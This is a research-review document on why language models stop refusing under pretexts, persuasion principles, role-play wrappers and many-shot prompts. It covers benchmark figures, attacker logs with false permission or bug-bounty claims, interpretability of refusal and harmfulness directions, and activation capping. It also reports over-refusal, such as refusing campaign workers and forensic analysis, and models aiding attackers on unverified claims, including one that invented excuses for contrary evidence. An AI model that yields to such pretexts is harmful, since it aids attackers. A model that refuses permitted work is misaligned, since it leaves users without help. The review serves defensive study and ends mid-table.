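Users can justify a sensitive request without giving the model a character to play, for example by saying that they teach a class, test security for a living or own the computer in question. Such explanations often lower refusal rates, though some raise them. Whether a drop is a fault depends largely on what the model then writes.

### Bad arguments for a good reason

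In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to deflect 80 claims, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", with deliberately bad arguments. Most requests named a fallacy: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the person who made the claim) or red herring (changing the subject). Kanke put the requests into seven framings and collected five answers to each version, 23,990 in all. Two judge models, which couldn't see the framing, agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, though no human checked their labels.

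DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused about 1% of requests or fewer in every framing. The other two models reacted strongly to the wording:

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Coaching students to recognise manipulation | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Working on a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Stated intent to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
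| Model chooses among the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Request to dodge the claim, no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| The same, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

The rates of about a third for plain requests are averages over very different results. Both models refused nearly all requests for an ad hominem argument but accepted most requests for the other two fallacies. The ad hominem requests also named a fictional opponent, which may have caused some of the refusals.

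Coaching almost eliminated refusals, but the stated purpose may not be the only reason. The coaching prompt also gave the model a role and asked for an example rather than a reply to an opponent. Refusals were about as rare when the user gave no purpose and let the model pick the fallacy. Claude had refused nearly every plain request for an ad hominem argument, but when given the choice it picked ad hominem more often than either alternative, although it usually added disclaimers that undercut the argument. Kanke concludes that the models were responding to the structure of the request as a whole. The claim being argued mattered little, with average refusal rates between 19% and 30% across the 80 claims.

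In all four models, between 89% and 99% of answers under the coaching framing named the fallacy right beside the example. Across all framings, DeepSeek did this in only 19% of its answers and Grok in 31%. Coaching made these two models more likely to name the fallacy, although it didn't change how often they refused.

### When answering is the right response

A teacher who wants students to spot whataboutism needs labelled examples to show them. A user who lied about having a class would get a labelled example too, but could easily edit it to use on an opponent, and Kanke leaves open whether labelled fallacies do less damage in practice. But a bad argument about the capital of Japan can't do much damage, so answering seems right even though the model can't confirm that the class exists.

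By contrast, instructions for making a dangerous substance would be the same for a chemistry teacher and a poisoner, and a note that they are for teaching makes them no less usable. The answer is safe only if the claim is true. A fall in refusals is therefore correct if the context makes the answer itself less harmful or is good evidence that this user won't misuse it. It is a failure if the model gives the same harmful help because of one unsupported sentence. Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that posing a harmful request as a moral dilemma also defeats many models' refusals. They propose training models to explain such dilemmas without giving actionable help.

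Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases. GPT-5.5 refused 0% of the coaching requests and 2% of the requests that asked it to dodge a claim but named no fallacy. But nearly all its coaching answers were labelled, while Kanke's averages imply that at least 88% of its answers to the requests that named no fallacy were ready-to-use deflections with no label or disclaimer.

Some of the increases in refusals are also hard to defend. Extra caution is reasonable when a user announces that they want to manipulate someone, but Claude refused campaign workers even more often, and deflecting questions is legal and very common in campaigns. Users can also avoid these refusals by leaving out their purpose, so the refusals mostly stop people who are candid. GPT-5.5 usually supplied whataboutism to users who gave no reason for wanting it, but refused everyone who mentioned a campaign.

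### Persuasion that has nothing to do with safety

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models respond to the kinds of persuasion that work on people. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that made the same request with and without one of seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The persuasive prompts raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

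Insulting a user who has asked for it does little harm, and GPT-4o mini was a small model without a reasoning step. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, therefore ran a larger experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Every request asked for help making one of six regulated substances. Each prompt had two versions, one with and one without one of seven persuasion principles. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% without the principles to 51.3% with them.

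| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | An easier request, already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie to the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A suggestion that others ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 54% | 63% |
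| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | More effort spent on a favour for the model | 24% | 31% |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. By the standard above, most of these increases are failures. Praise and deadlines have no bearing on whether drug instructions are safe to give. Some of the authority and unity prompts set the question in an imagined scene and changed only which character asked it, so the real user would receive the same instructions either way.

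Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of tactics, because the effect of each principle depended heavily on how they worded it. Wording also mattered in the prompts without persuasion. They asked about the same six substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced. Some of these prompts already contained other framing, such as a chemistry student role or a remark that universities teach the subject. The versions with and without persuasion shared that framing, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the experiment wasn't entirely free of personas.

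Commitment, the strongest principle, also resembles a few-shot jailbreak. The model had answered a related request earlier in the conversation, and that answer could have worked as a demonstration. Without the commitment prompts, the average increase would be about 12 points instead of 16.

The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with in a pilot. This left room for compliance to rise or fall, but 35% is therefore not these models' usual rate of compliance with drug requests. A model judge sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers that withheld key details, and full answers. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73. The headline rates don't show how many of the additional answers were partial.

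The increase fell from nearly 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026, and Meincke and colleagues think this is because reasoning models are more resistant. They may be right, but the requests also changed, so the comparison can't confirm it. The models did sometimes identify the tactic in their reasoning traces, and one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". The researchers suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and favour their relatives, and from training that rewards cooperative answers. They say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

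### False pretexts in real attacks

The security research group Cisco Talos analysed prompt logs from computers running AI coding tools, which hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published that August, reports that most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission and the model went ahead, with no sophisticated encoding or trickery. One of the most common claims was that the user owned the equipment, and many users described their work as a hacking competition or as bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

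One user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then said that the addresses belonged to former members of their own website. The model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for evidence against that claim, file names that pointed to other companies.

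In other conversations, some models asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement before testing a company's systems, and one refused to go beyond checks that left the systems unchanged. The models applied these limits inconsistently. In some cases, a user got past them just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. In another, a model began to resist only after it had built the basic attack tool.

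Plain claims are common in the logs, but we can't tell how much they mattered because nobody sent the same requests without them. The people who left their logs exposed may also be less careful than most attackers, and some weren't attackers. One appeared to be a legitimate researcher with a real client programme and a list of systems they were allowed to test. For several others, Cisco Talos couldn't tell whether the story was true.

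Well-resourced groups use similar stories. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that targeted about 30 organisations and breached a handful of them. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play, though the false identity was the operators', not Claude's. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine, so the story may account for only part of their success.

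Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) includes something closer to a before-and-after comparison. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. This single exchange is weak evidence, since asking again without the story might also have worked. But the attacker evidently thought the story helped, and Google reports that they kept using it for several weeks. An Iranian group in the same report posed as a student with a university project.

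Google says it strengthened the model and its filters after these cases. Attackers kept using false research stories, now often combined with an expert persona for the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one such case from a Chinese state-linked group in February, and GTIG reported another in May.

### Why the model can't check

Google also points out that the competition prompts would have been harmless from a real competitor. A competitor and an attacker can send identical text, like the shopkeeper and the thief in OpenAI's Model Spec, and in an ordinary chat the model has only that text to judge by.

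A claim can still be useful evidence, at least until attackers learn to make it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to test a website for weaknesses, and 50 of them are attackers. At first, 60% of the honest users say they have permission, and 20% of the attackers falsely say the same. Of the 580 people who make the claim, 10 are attackers, or 1.7%, compared with 5% of everyone who asks. Once the attackers learn that the claim works, all 50 make it. They then make up 8.1% of the people claiming permission, so the claim is now a slight reason for suspicion, even though 92% of those making it are telling the truth.

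Whether to help that group depends on what the answer could do. A small share of attackers may be acceptable if the answer is widely available in textbooks, but not if it could help someone cause mass deaths. Refusing can also cause harm. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response.

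Asking for proof has limited value because a letter or link pasted into a conversation is only more text from the same user. Even a genuine bug bounty page doesn't show that this user will follow its rules. A model can check whether a claim fits the rest of the conversation, which would have been enough in the bulk email case. It can also look for an answer that would be acceptable whether or not the claim is true, such as a fallacy labelled as one. When help is safe to give only to certain people, someone has to verify the user outside the conversation, as some companies do for security professionals.

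## What changes inside a model when role-play removes a refusal?

Refusal rates show that role-play works, but not how. Role-play could stop the model from detecting that a request is harmful, or it could weaken the effect of that detection on the answer. Many of the reasoning traces that Qin and colleagues studied contained a mention of the risk before the model complied, but these are only indirect evidence of how a model reaches its answer. With open models, researchers can instead examine the numbers a model computes before it writes anything.

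### Internal states and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The state at the last word of a request therefore reflects the request and any text before it, while the state at the marker where the answer begins reflects the whole prompt.

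Researchers look for directions in these states by comparing averages. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), a direction in which only the first number changes. The further a new state lies in that direction, the more it resembles the state for a typical harmful request. Researchers can also use the activation steering described earlier, adding the difference to a state while the model is running to see whether the answer changes.

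In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones and found a direction that controls refusal (recounted in Chua, Wu and colleagues, *HARC*, 2026). Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. Because the direction came from that comparison, other researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

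### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. The model's internal state for an answered harmful request should be close to its states for other harmful requests if the state represents harmfulness, and close to its states for other answered requests if it represents refusal.

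Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, whether or not the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

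Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions had different meanings. Zhao and colleagues therefore attached a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replies "No" for a request such as how to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed that reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally didn't.

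In an online discussion, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction mostly makes refusal words more likely, and that "No" was the only such word available. They left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer. The test is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction, which changed how the model assessed a request, than about what the refusal direction represents.

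Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the model that complied still had the information it needed to refuse. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen text.

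Other jailbreaks do seem to hide a request's harmfulness from the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal at the end of the instructions in most of the models tested, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. The effect also depends on the type of jailbreak. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the DAN persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while hiding a request in computer code suppressed both.

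A third method, in which another model rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. Evidently, the refusal signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

Both signals were strong again once the model was writing a harmful answer in response to DAN or a rewritten request. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal comes back too late, after the model has committed to complying.

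### Where the difference between harmful and harmless fades

Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play in particular. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and 400 from HarmBench. For each one they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. Their four wrappers set the request in an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence assignment, a red-team exercise or a historical case study. All four models they tested refused far less often with the wrappers:

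| Model | AdvBench: no wrapper | AdvBench: average of four wrappers | HarmBench: no wrapper | HarmBench: average of four wrappers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Gemma's low starting refusal rates may be partly an artefact of the labelling. A screen for set phrases produced the refusal labels for the first three models. In a separate run on about half the AdvBench requests, model judges labelled 98.8% of Gemma's responses to the unwrapped requests as refusals.

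The system prompt also changed between the two conditions. Llama and both Qwen models received a short system message telling them to be a helpful assistant with the plain requests, but not with the wrapped ones. The table therefore shows the combined effect of adding the wrapper and removing the message. Gemma's chat template doesn't accept system messages, so its comparison doesn't have this problem. The separate run also kept the system message policy the same throughout. The average refusal rate of the first three models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4% in that run, so the missing message can't explain most of the drop.

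To see what happened internally, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They call the difference *r* when there is no wrapper and *δ* when there is one. A projection score then measures how much of the original difference remains:

ρ = ⟨*δ*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in *δ* and *r*, and the denominator is the squared length of *r*. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

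If *r* = (2, 0), its squared length is 4. For a wrapped difference of *δ* = (1.6, 0.5), the numerator is 1.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.2, and the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. For *δ* = (0.2, 0.3), the numerator is 0.4 and the score is 0.1. The second number in *δ* doesn't affect the score because the second number in *r* is 0.

The researchers calculated the score over the tokens of the request and again over the template tokens just before the answer, with a separate *r* for each place. They also separated the requests that the model stopped refusing from those that it still refused inside the wrapper. These are the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

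| Model | At the request: refusal lost | At the request: refusal kept | Before the answer: refusal lost | Before the answer: refusal kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 has no figures for kept refusals because it refused nothing inside the wrappers. In the other three models, the score at the request was 0.75 to 0.80 when the refusal disappeared and much the same when it survived. Just before the answer, the score was 0.09 to 0.14 when the refusal disappeared and 0.26 to 0.30 when it survived. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation". The name assumes that something normally relays the difference between harmful and harmless requests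 to the point where the model starts its answer.

A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk, turned away from its original direction, or both. In the worked example, (0.2, 0.3) is 18% as long as *r* and has a cosine similarity to *r* of 0.55. Multiplying the two gives the score of 0.1. The real figures for Qwen 2.5 are similar, at 17% and 0.53. Shrinkage was the more consistent sign of a lost refusal. The difference had shrunk more for lost refusals in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper where the researchers could compare the two groups, but it had turned further in only 13 of them.

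Part of the contrast between the two places arises because instructions that come after the request can't affect the states of the request's own tokens, so they can't weaken the difference there. Even where the score is low, the model could still represent harm in a form that this average doesn't capture. The comparison between lost and kept refusals avoids the problem of position because it uses the same place in both groups. Some of the groups were tiny, with Llama keeping only four of its AdvBench refusals under the academic wrapper, but the gap remained when the researchers left out wrappers with fewer than 20 kept refusals.

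### How persona, scenario and instructions combine

The separate run also tested every combination of the wrappers' three parts (persona, scenario and response instructions) on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 over all four wrappers. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor harmful compliance.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
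| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part had a fairly small effect alone. If the effects added up, the full wrapper would produce harmful compliance about 35% of the time, less than half the actual rate. The persona added about 4 points to a plain request but 31 points once the scenario was present, so testing the persona alone would have missed most of its effect.

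Refusal rates are again an imperfect guide to harm. Prompts that combined a persona with a scenario had almost the same refusal rate as prompts that combined a scenario with instructions, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the second combination.

Personas had a larger effect in the tests by Qin and colleagues, where villain personas alone raised harmful compliance by about 30 points in two models. The choice of characters may explain the difference, because Chowdhury and colleagues used professional settings, which give a persona less reason to approve of harm.

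The exact size of these interactions is uncertain. With Qwen3 included, adding instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and adding a scenario to instructions raised it by 38.4. But the judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses in this run as uncertain. If all of those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the increases would shrink to 17.9 and 9.9 points, and the finding that scenario and instructions reinforce each other could even reverse.

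### Restoring the refusal

The scores show only that a weaker difference correlates with fewer refusals. To test whether the weaker difference causes the drop, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the prompt unchanged and edited the model's states just before the answer. When the model was reading a wrapped harmful request, they added back *r* − *δ*, which the wrapper had removed.

On the AdvBench requests that Llama had stopped refusing, the best edit brought its refusal rate back to 100% with every wrapper. The best results were 92% to 100% for Gemma and 71% to 100% for Qwen 2.5, depending on the wrapper. For Qwen3, the edit restored all refusals with the historical wrapper but almost none with the military one. These figures are optimistic because the researchers searched over many layers and strengths and tested each edit on the same requests they had used to calculate it.

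In a stricter test, the team calculated edits for individual parts of the wrapper on one set of requests and applied them to 258 others. Each edit moved the model's state towards its average state when that part was missing. Most of the 258 requests had already appeared in the team's earlier analyses. The table shows the change in harmful compliance in percentage points, averaged over the military and red-team wrappers.

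| Part whose internal effect the edit reverses | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario (instructions also present) | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Instructions (scenario also present) | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Persona (both others present) | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The scenario edit also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Gemma with the military wrapper, refusals of harmless requests went from about 2% to nearly 100%. An edit like this makes refusal more likely in general, but doesn't restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

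The unedited answers to those harmless requests were poor. Without the persona, the rest of the military wrapper made 82% of Gemma's answers repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% were useful. After the edit, more than 40% were useful, because a refusal can include a helpful alternative. In Llama, the red-team scenario and instructions led the judge to label 31% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had drifted into harmful content or the judge had made mistakes.

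The researchers also looked for the parts of Llama responsible and found three attention heads in a single layer that had a large influence. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56 points. Random groups of heads from the same layer had no comparable effect. Giving the three heads their scenario outputs when the prompt had no scenario raised harmful compliance by only about 20 points, so these heads are only part of the explanation.

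Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Transferring outputs between prompts of these two kinds changed compliance, but so did transferring them between different wordings of the analysis prompt. What the heads detect is still unclear. The edits show only that the states just before the answer influence refusal. The researchers don't claim that the edits work by restoring the difference that the projection score measures.

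The pattern also appeared outside the main experiments. With its reasoning step turned on, Qwen3 still complied with about 90% of wrapped requests, and its score before the reasoning began was again very low. In Llama 3.1 70B, the red-team wrapper lowered refusals only from 95.0% to 64.8%, far less than in the 8B model. But the requests it stopped refusing had the same combination of scores, 0.74 at the request and 0.07 before the answer. All these models are open and much less capable than current commercial ones, the requests were all in English, and no independent human reviewers audited the final labels.

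### The Assistant Axis

Chowdhury and colleagues measured how a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured which character the model is playing. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 275 roles ranging from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan.

For each role, the researchers wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 responses. A judge model removed the responses that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the model's states over the tokens of the remaining responses to get a vector for the role, with separate vectors for full and partial role-play. Some roles therefore had two vectors, and the 275 roles gave 377 to 463 vectors in total, depending on the model. They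 did the same for the model's normal behaviour, using either no system prompt or one telling it to answer as itself.

They next used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator were at one end and fantastical or dramatic characters were at the other. The order of the roles along this direction was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. In the models' representations, personas therefore seem to differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

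The axis itself comes from a simpler calculation:

Assistant Axis = average state as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

The second average includes only the vectors for full role-play. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction close to the one from the principal component analysis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in each model's middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the main direction of variation might mean something else in another model.

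Some of this structure exists before post-training. The researchers used the axis from the finished models to steer pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, which had not been trained as assistants. The steered models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals when asked to complete a sentence about their job. Post-training probably builds the Assistant partly from such characters, which fits the persona selection idea of Marks and colleagues.

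Lu and colleagues tested the axis's link to jailbreaks using 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the models towards the Assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful responses. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models usually gave a harmless answer on the same subject instead. Steering the other way raised the harmful rate a little, though it had less room to rise.

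In one conversation, a user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to act as a broker of inside information, and its position moved away from the Assistant end as it answered unethical requests. It moved back when the user asked ordinary questions about how things work. By the end, Qwen refused a new harmful request in half of the repeated samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. In the study's simulated conversations, the user's latest message predicted the model's position well, which suggests that a persona lasts only if the conversation keeps supporting it.

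### Activation capping

Constant steering would alter every answer, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes a state only when it falls too far from the Assistant end:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the state, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed along the axis. Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and *τ* = 2. A state of (2.6, 1) has a position of 2.6, which is above the minimum, so it doesn't change. A state of (0.5, 3) has a position of 0.5, which is 1.5 too low, so the formula adds 1.5 along the axis and the state becomes (2, 3). The second number, which might carry the subject of the conversation, stays the same.

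The best settings applied the limit at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The paper doesn't report capping results for Gemma.

These are relative reductions, and the starting rates were high. If a model gives harmful responses 65% to 88% of the time, a 60% cut still leaves a rate of 26% to 35%, many times the rate without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using results from these same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

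Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. However, the chosen limit was close to the average position of ordinary Assistant responses, so capping must also change a good share of normal states. The benchmark scores are better evidence that capping does little harm, but they didn't cover fiction or role-play, where users want the model to leave its default persona. The conversation about inside information is encouraging, though it is a single example. In it, the capped model was still willing to take on the role and then redirected or refused the harmful requests.

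### Being like the Assistant is not the same as being safe

An angel would be unlike a software assistant but might still refuse to help with a crime. If safety depended only on a persona's distance from the Assistant, a model playing an angel should be about as dangerous as one playing a demon.

Lu and colleagues tested how well distance from the Assistant predicts harmful responses. They used role prompts to begin 2,750 conversations with a harmless question, then followed each with 440 different harmful questions in turn. The model's position on the axis during its first answer correlated moderately with the rate of later harmful responses (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. States near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful responses. Further away, the results depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but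 the demon produced more harmful responses.

The moral paragons tested by Qin and colleagues are also hard to explain by distance from the Assistant alone. They made most models safer than using no persona, although a fictional hero is presumably further from the Assistant than the default is. The axis seems to show whether a model has left the character its developers trained to be safe, but it doesn't show whether the new character is good or bad.

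A response can also sound like an assistant's and still be harmful. In one published example, a persona prompt told Llama to play a stubborn scientist, and the user asked how to design an experiment that would produce the desired result. Without steering, the model boasted about picking suitable participants and adjusting the data. With steering towards the Assistant, it gave a sober list of steps but still accepted the goal of getting the desired result. A judge that weighted tone too heavily might count this as a complete success.

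Some professional roles, such as analyst and researcher, are already close to the Assistant on the Assistant Axis. Chowdhury and colleagues removed nearly all refusals with wrappers that used academic, military and historical analysis. Nobody measured where those wrappers fall on the axis, but a jailbreak that casts the model as a careful analyst may not move it far from the Assistant, in which case capping would do little to stop it.

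### Do the two accounts fit together?

The accounts could describe two stages of one process. Refusing harmful requests is part of the Assistant's character, so when a model takes on another character, it may still detect the harm, but the harm may affect its answer less. The angel and the moral paragons would then be characters with their own reasons to refuse. The results for DAN in Llama 3.1 8B fit this idea, since that persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal.

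Other results suggest that persona is only part of the explanation. Prompts with a scenario and instructions but no persona text produced 65.8% harmful compliance, and reversing the persona's internal effect made little difference in three of the four models. However, a scenario might change the model's character even if it doesn't name one.

Restoring the lost difference between harmful and harmless requests mostly produced refusals, whereas moving a model towards the Assistant mostly produced harmless answers on the same subject. This suggests that the two edits repaired different faults, although the models and prompts also differed.

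The experiments also differ in timing, since Chowdhury and colleagues measured states just before the answer and Lu and colleagues averaged them over the answer. Once a model starts to answer as a villain, its context contains villainous text, so some of its distance from the Assistant could be a result of complying rather than a cause. The steering and capping experiments show that position on the axis affects harmful responses, but they do not show that a wrapper works by changing that position.

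Measuring the projection score and the distance from the Assistant in the same model, with the same wrappers, would help to show whether the accounts describe one process. If they do, capping should raise the score just before the answer, and the wrappers that lower the score most should also move the model furthest from the Assistant. If capping reduced harmful answers but left the score low, the two methods would be acting on different weaknesses, and a defence might need both.

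## Can training or added instructions remove the effect, and at what cost?

Developers can defend against these jailbreaks by changing a model's training, adding protective text to its prompt, or using activation capping, which edits the model's internal states while it runs. Some of these defences cut jailbreaks sharply, but they can make a model refuse harmless requests, drop characters it should play, or write duller answers.

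### Early defences against many-shot jailbreaking

The first attempts to train away many-shot jailbreaking were discouraging. Ordinary safety training had raised the intercept of the power law but barely changed the exponent, so Anil and colleagues tried training on the jailbreak itself. They fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave the same result, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix. A higher floor *K* would have capped the probability of a harmful reply, but neither method raised it noticeably.

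The fine-tuning taught the model to give good answers, so adding more demonstrations of an assistant behaving well no longer made good answers more likely. Harmful demonstrations could still lead the model to give harmful answers.

A 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues, cited by Anil and colleagues, suggests that training may not remove the effect. It assumes that a model performs Bayesian inference over its context. Under that assumption, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of, and training that makes a behaviour less likely at the outset only lengthens the prompt needed. Researchers dispute how closely real models fit the assumption, so the result doesn't prove that training must fail.

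Adding text to the prompt had mixed results. Without a defence, the attack with 205 demonstrations succeeded 61% of the time on requests about deception, somewhat below the 73% in the main experiment. Putting demonstrations of refusals before the prompt, a defence Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, lowered the rate to 54%. Placing warnings about jailbreaks both before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

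Position may explain much of the difference between the refusals and the warnings. The refusals came at the start, far from the real request, and Dai and Patel later found that harmful examples had the least influence when other examples separated them from the request. One of the warnings came right after the request. But the warnings were also instructions rather than examples, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of this from that of position. Anil and colleagues left the effect on harmless prompts for later work. A model given a jailbreak warning with every message might well treat ordinary users' requests as jailbreak attempts.

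Chen and colleagues have since proposed SafeEnd, which adds a single fixed safety demonstration. They liken a run of harmful demonstrations to fine-tuning that makes the model drift from its safe behaviour, and they designed the safety demonstration to counter that drift. SafeEnd requires no training or access to the model's weights, so a company could use it with a model it reaches only through an API.

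### Flattening the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did change the exponent, at least in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by combining two defences. One strips the chat template's role markers from anything the user types. An attacker can still paste in an invented dialogue, but has to label the speakers with imitation markers.

The other defence is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Many of these examples were many-shot jailbreaks, half of them with imitation markers. Each jailbreak ended with the assistant refusing or replying politely despite the preceding context. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers included to preserve the model's conversational skills and its ability to learn from examples.

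Two judge models then assessed the answers to the longest prompts, which had 48 demonstrations (28 for the third set of harmful requests). The table gives the average share of appropriate responses.

| Test | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
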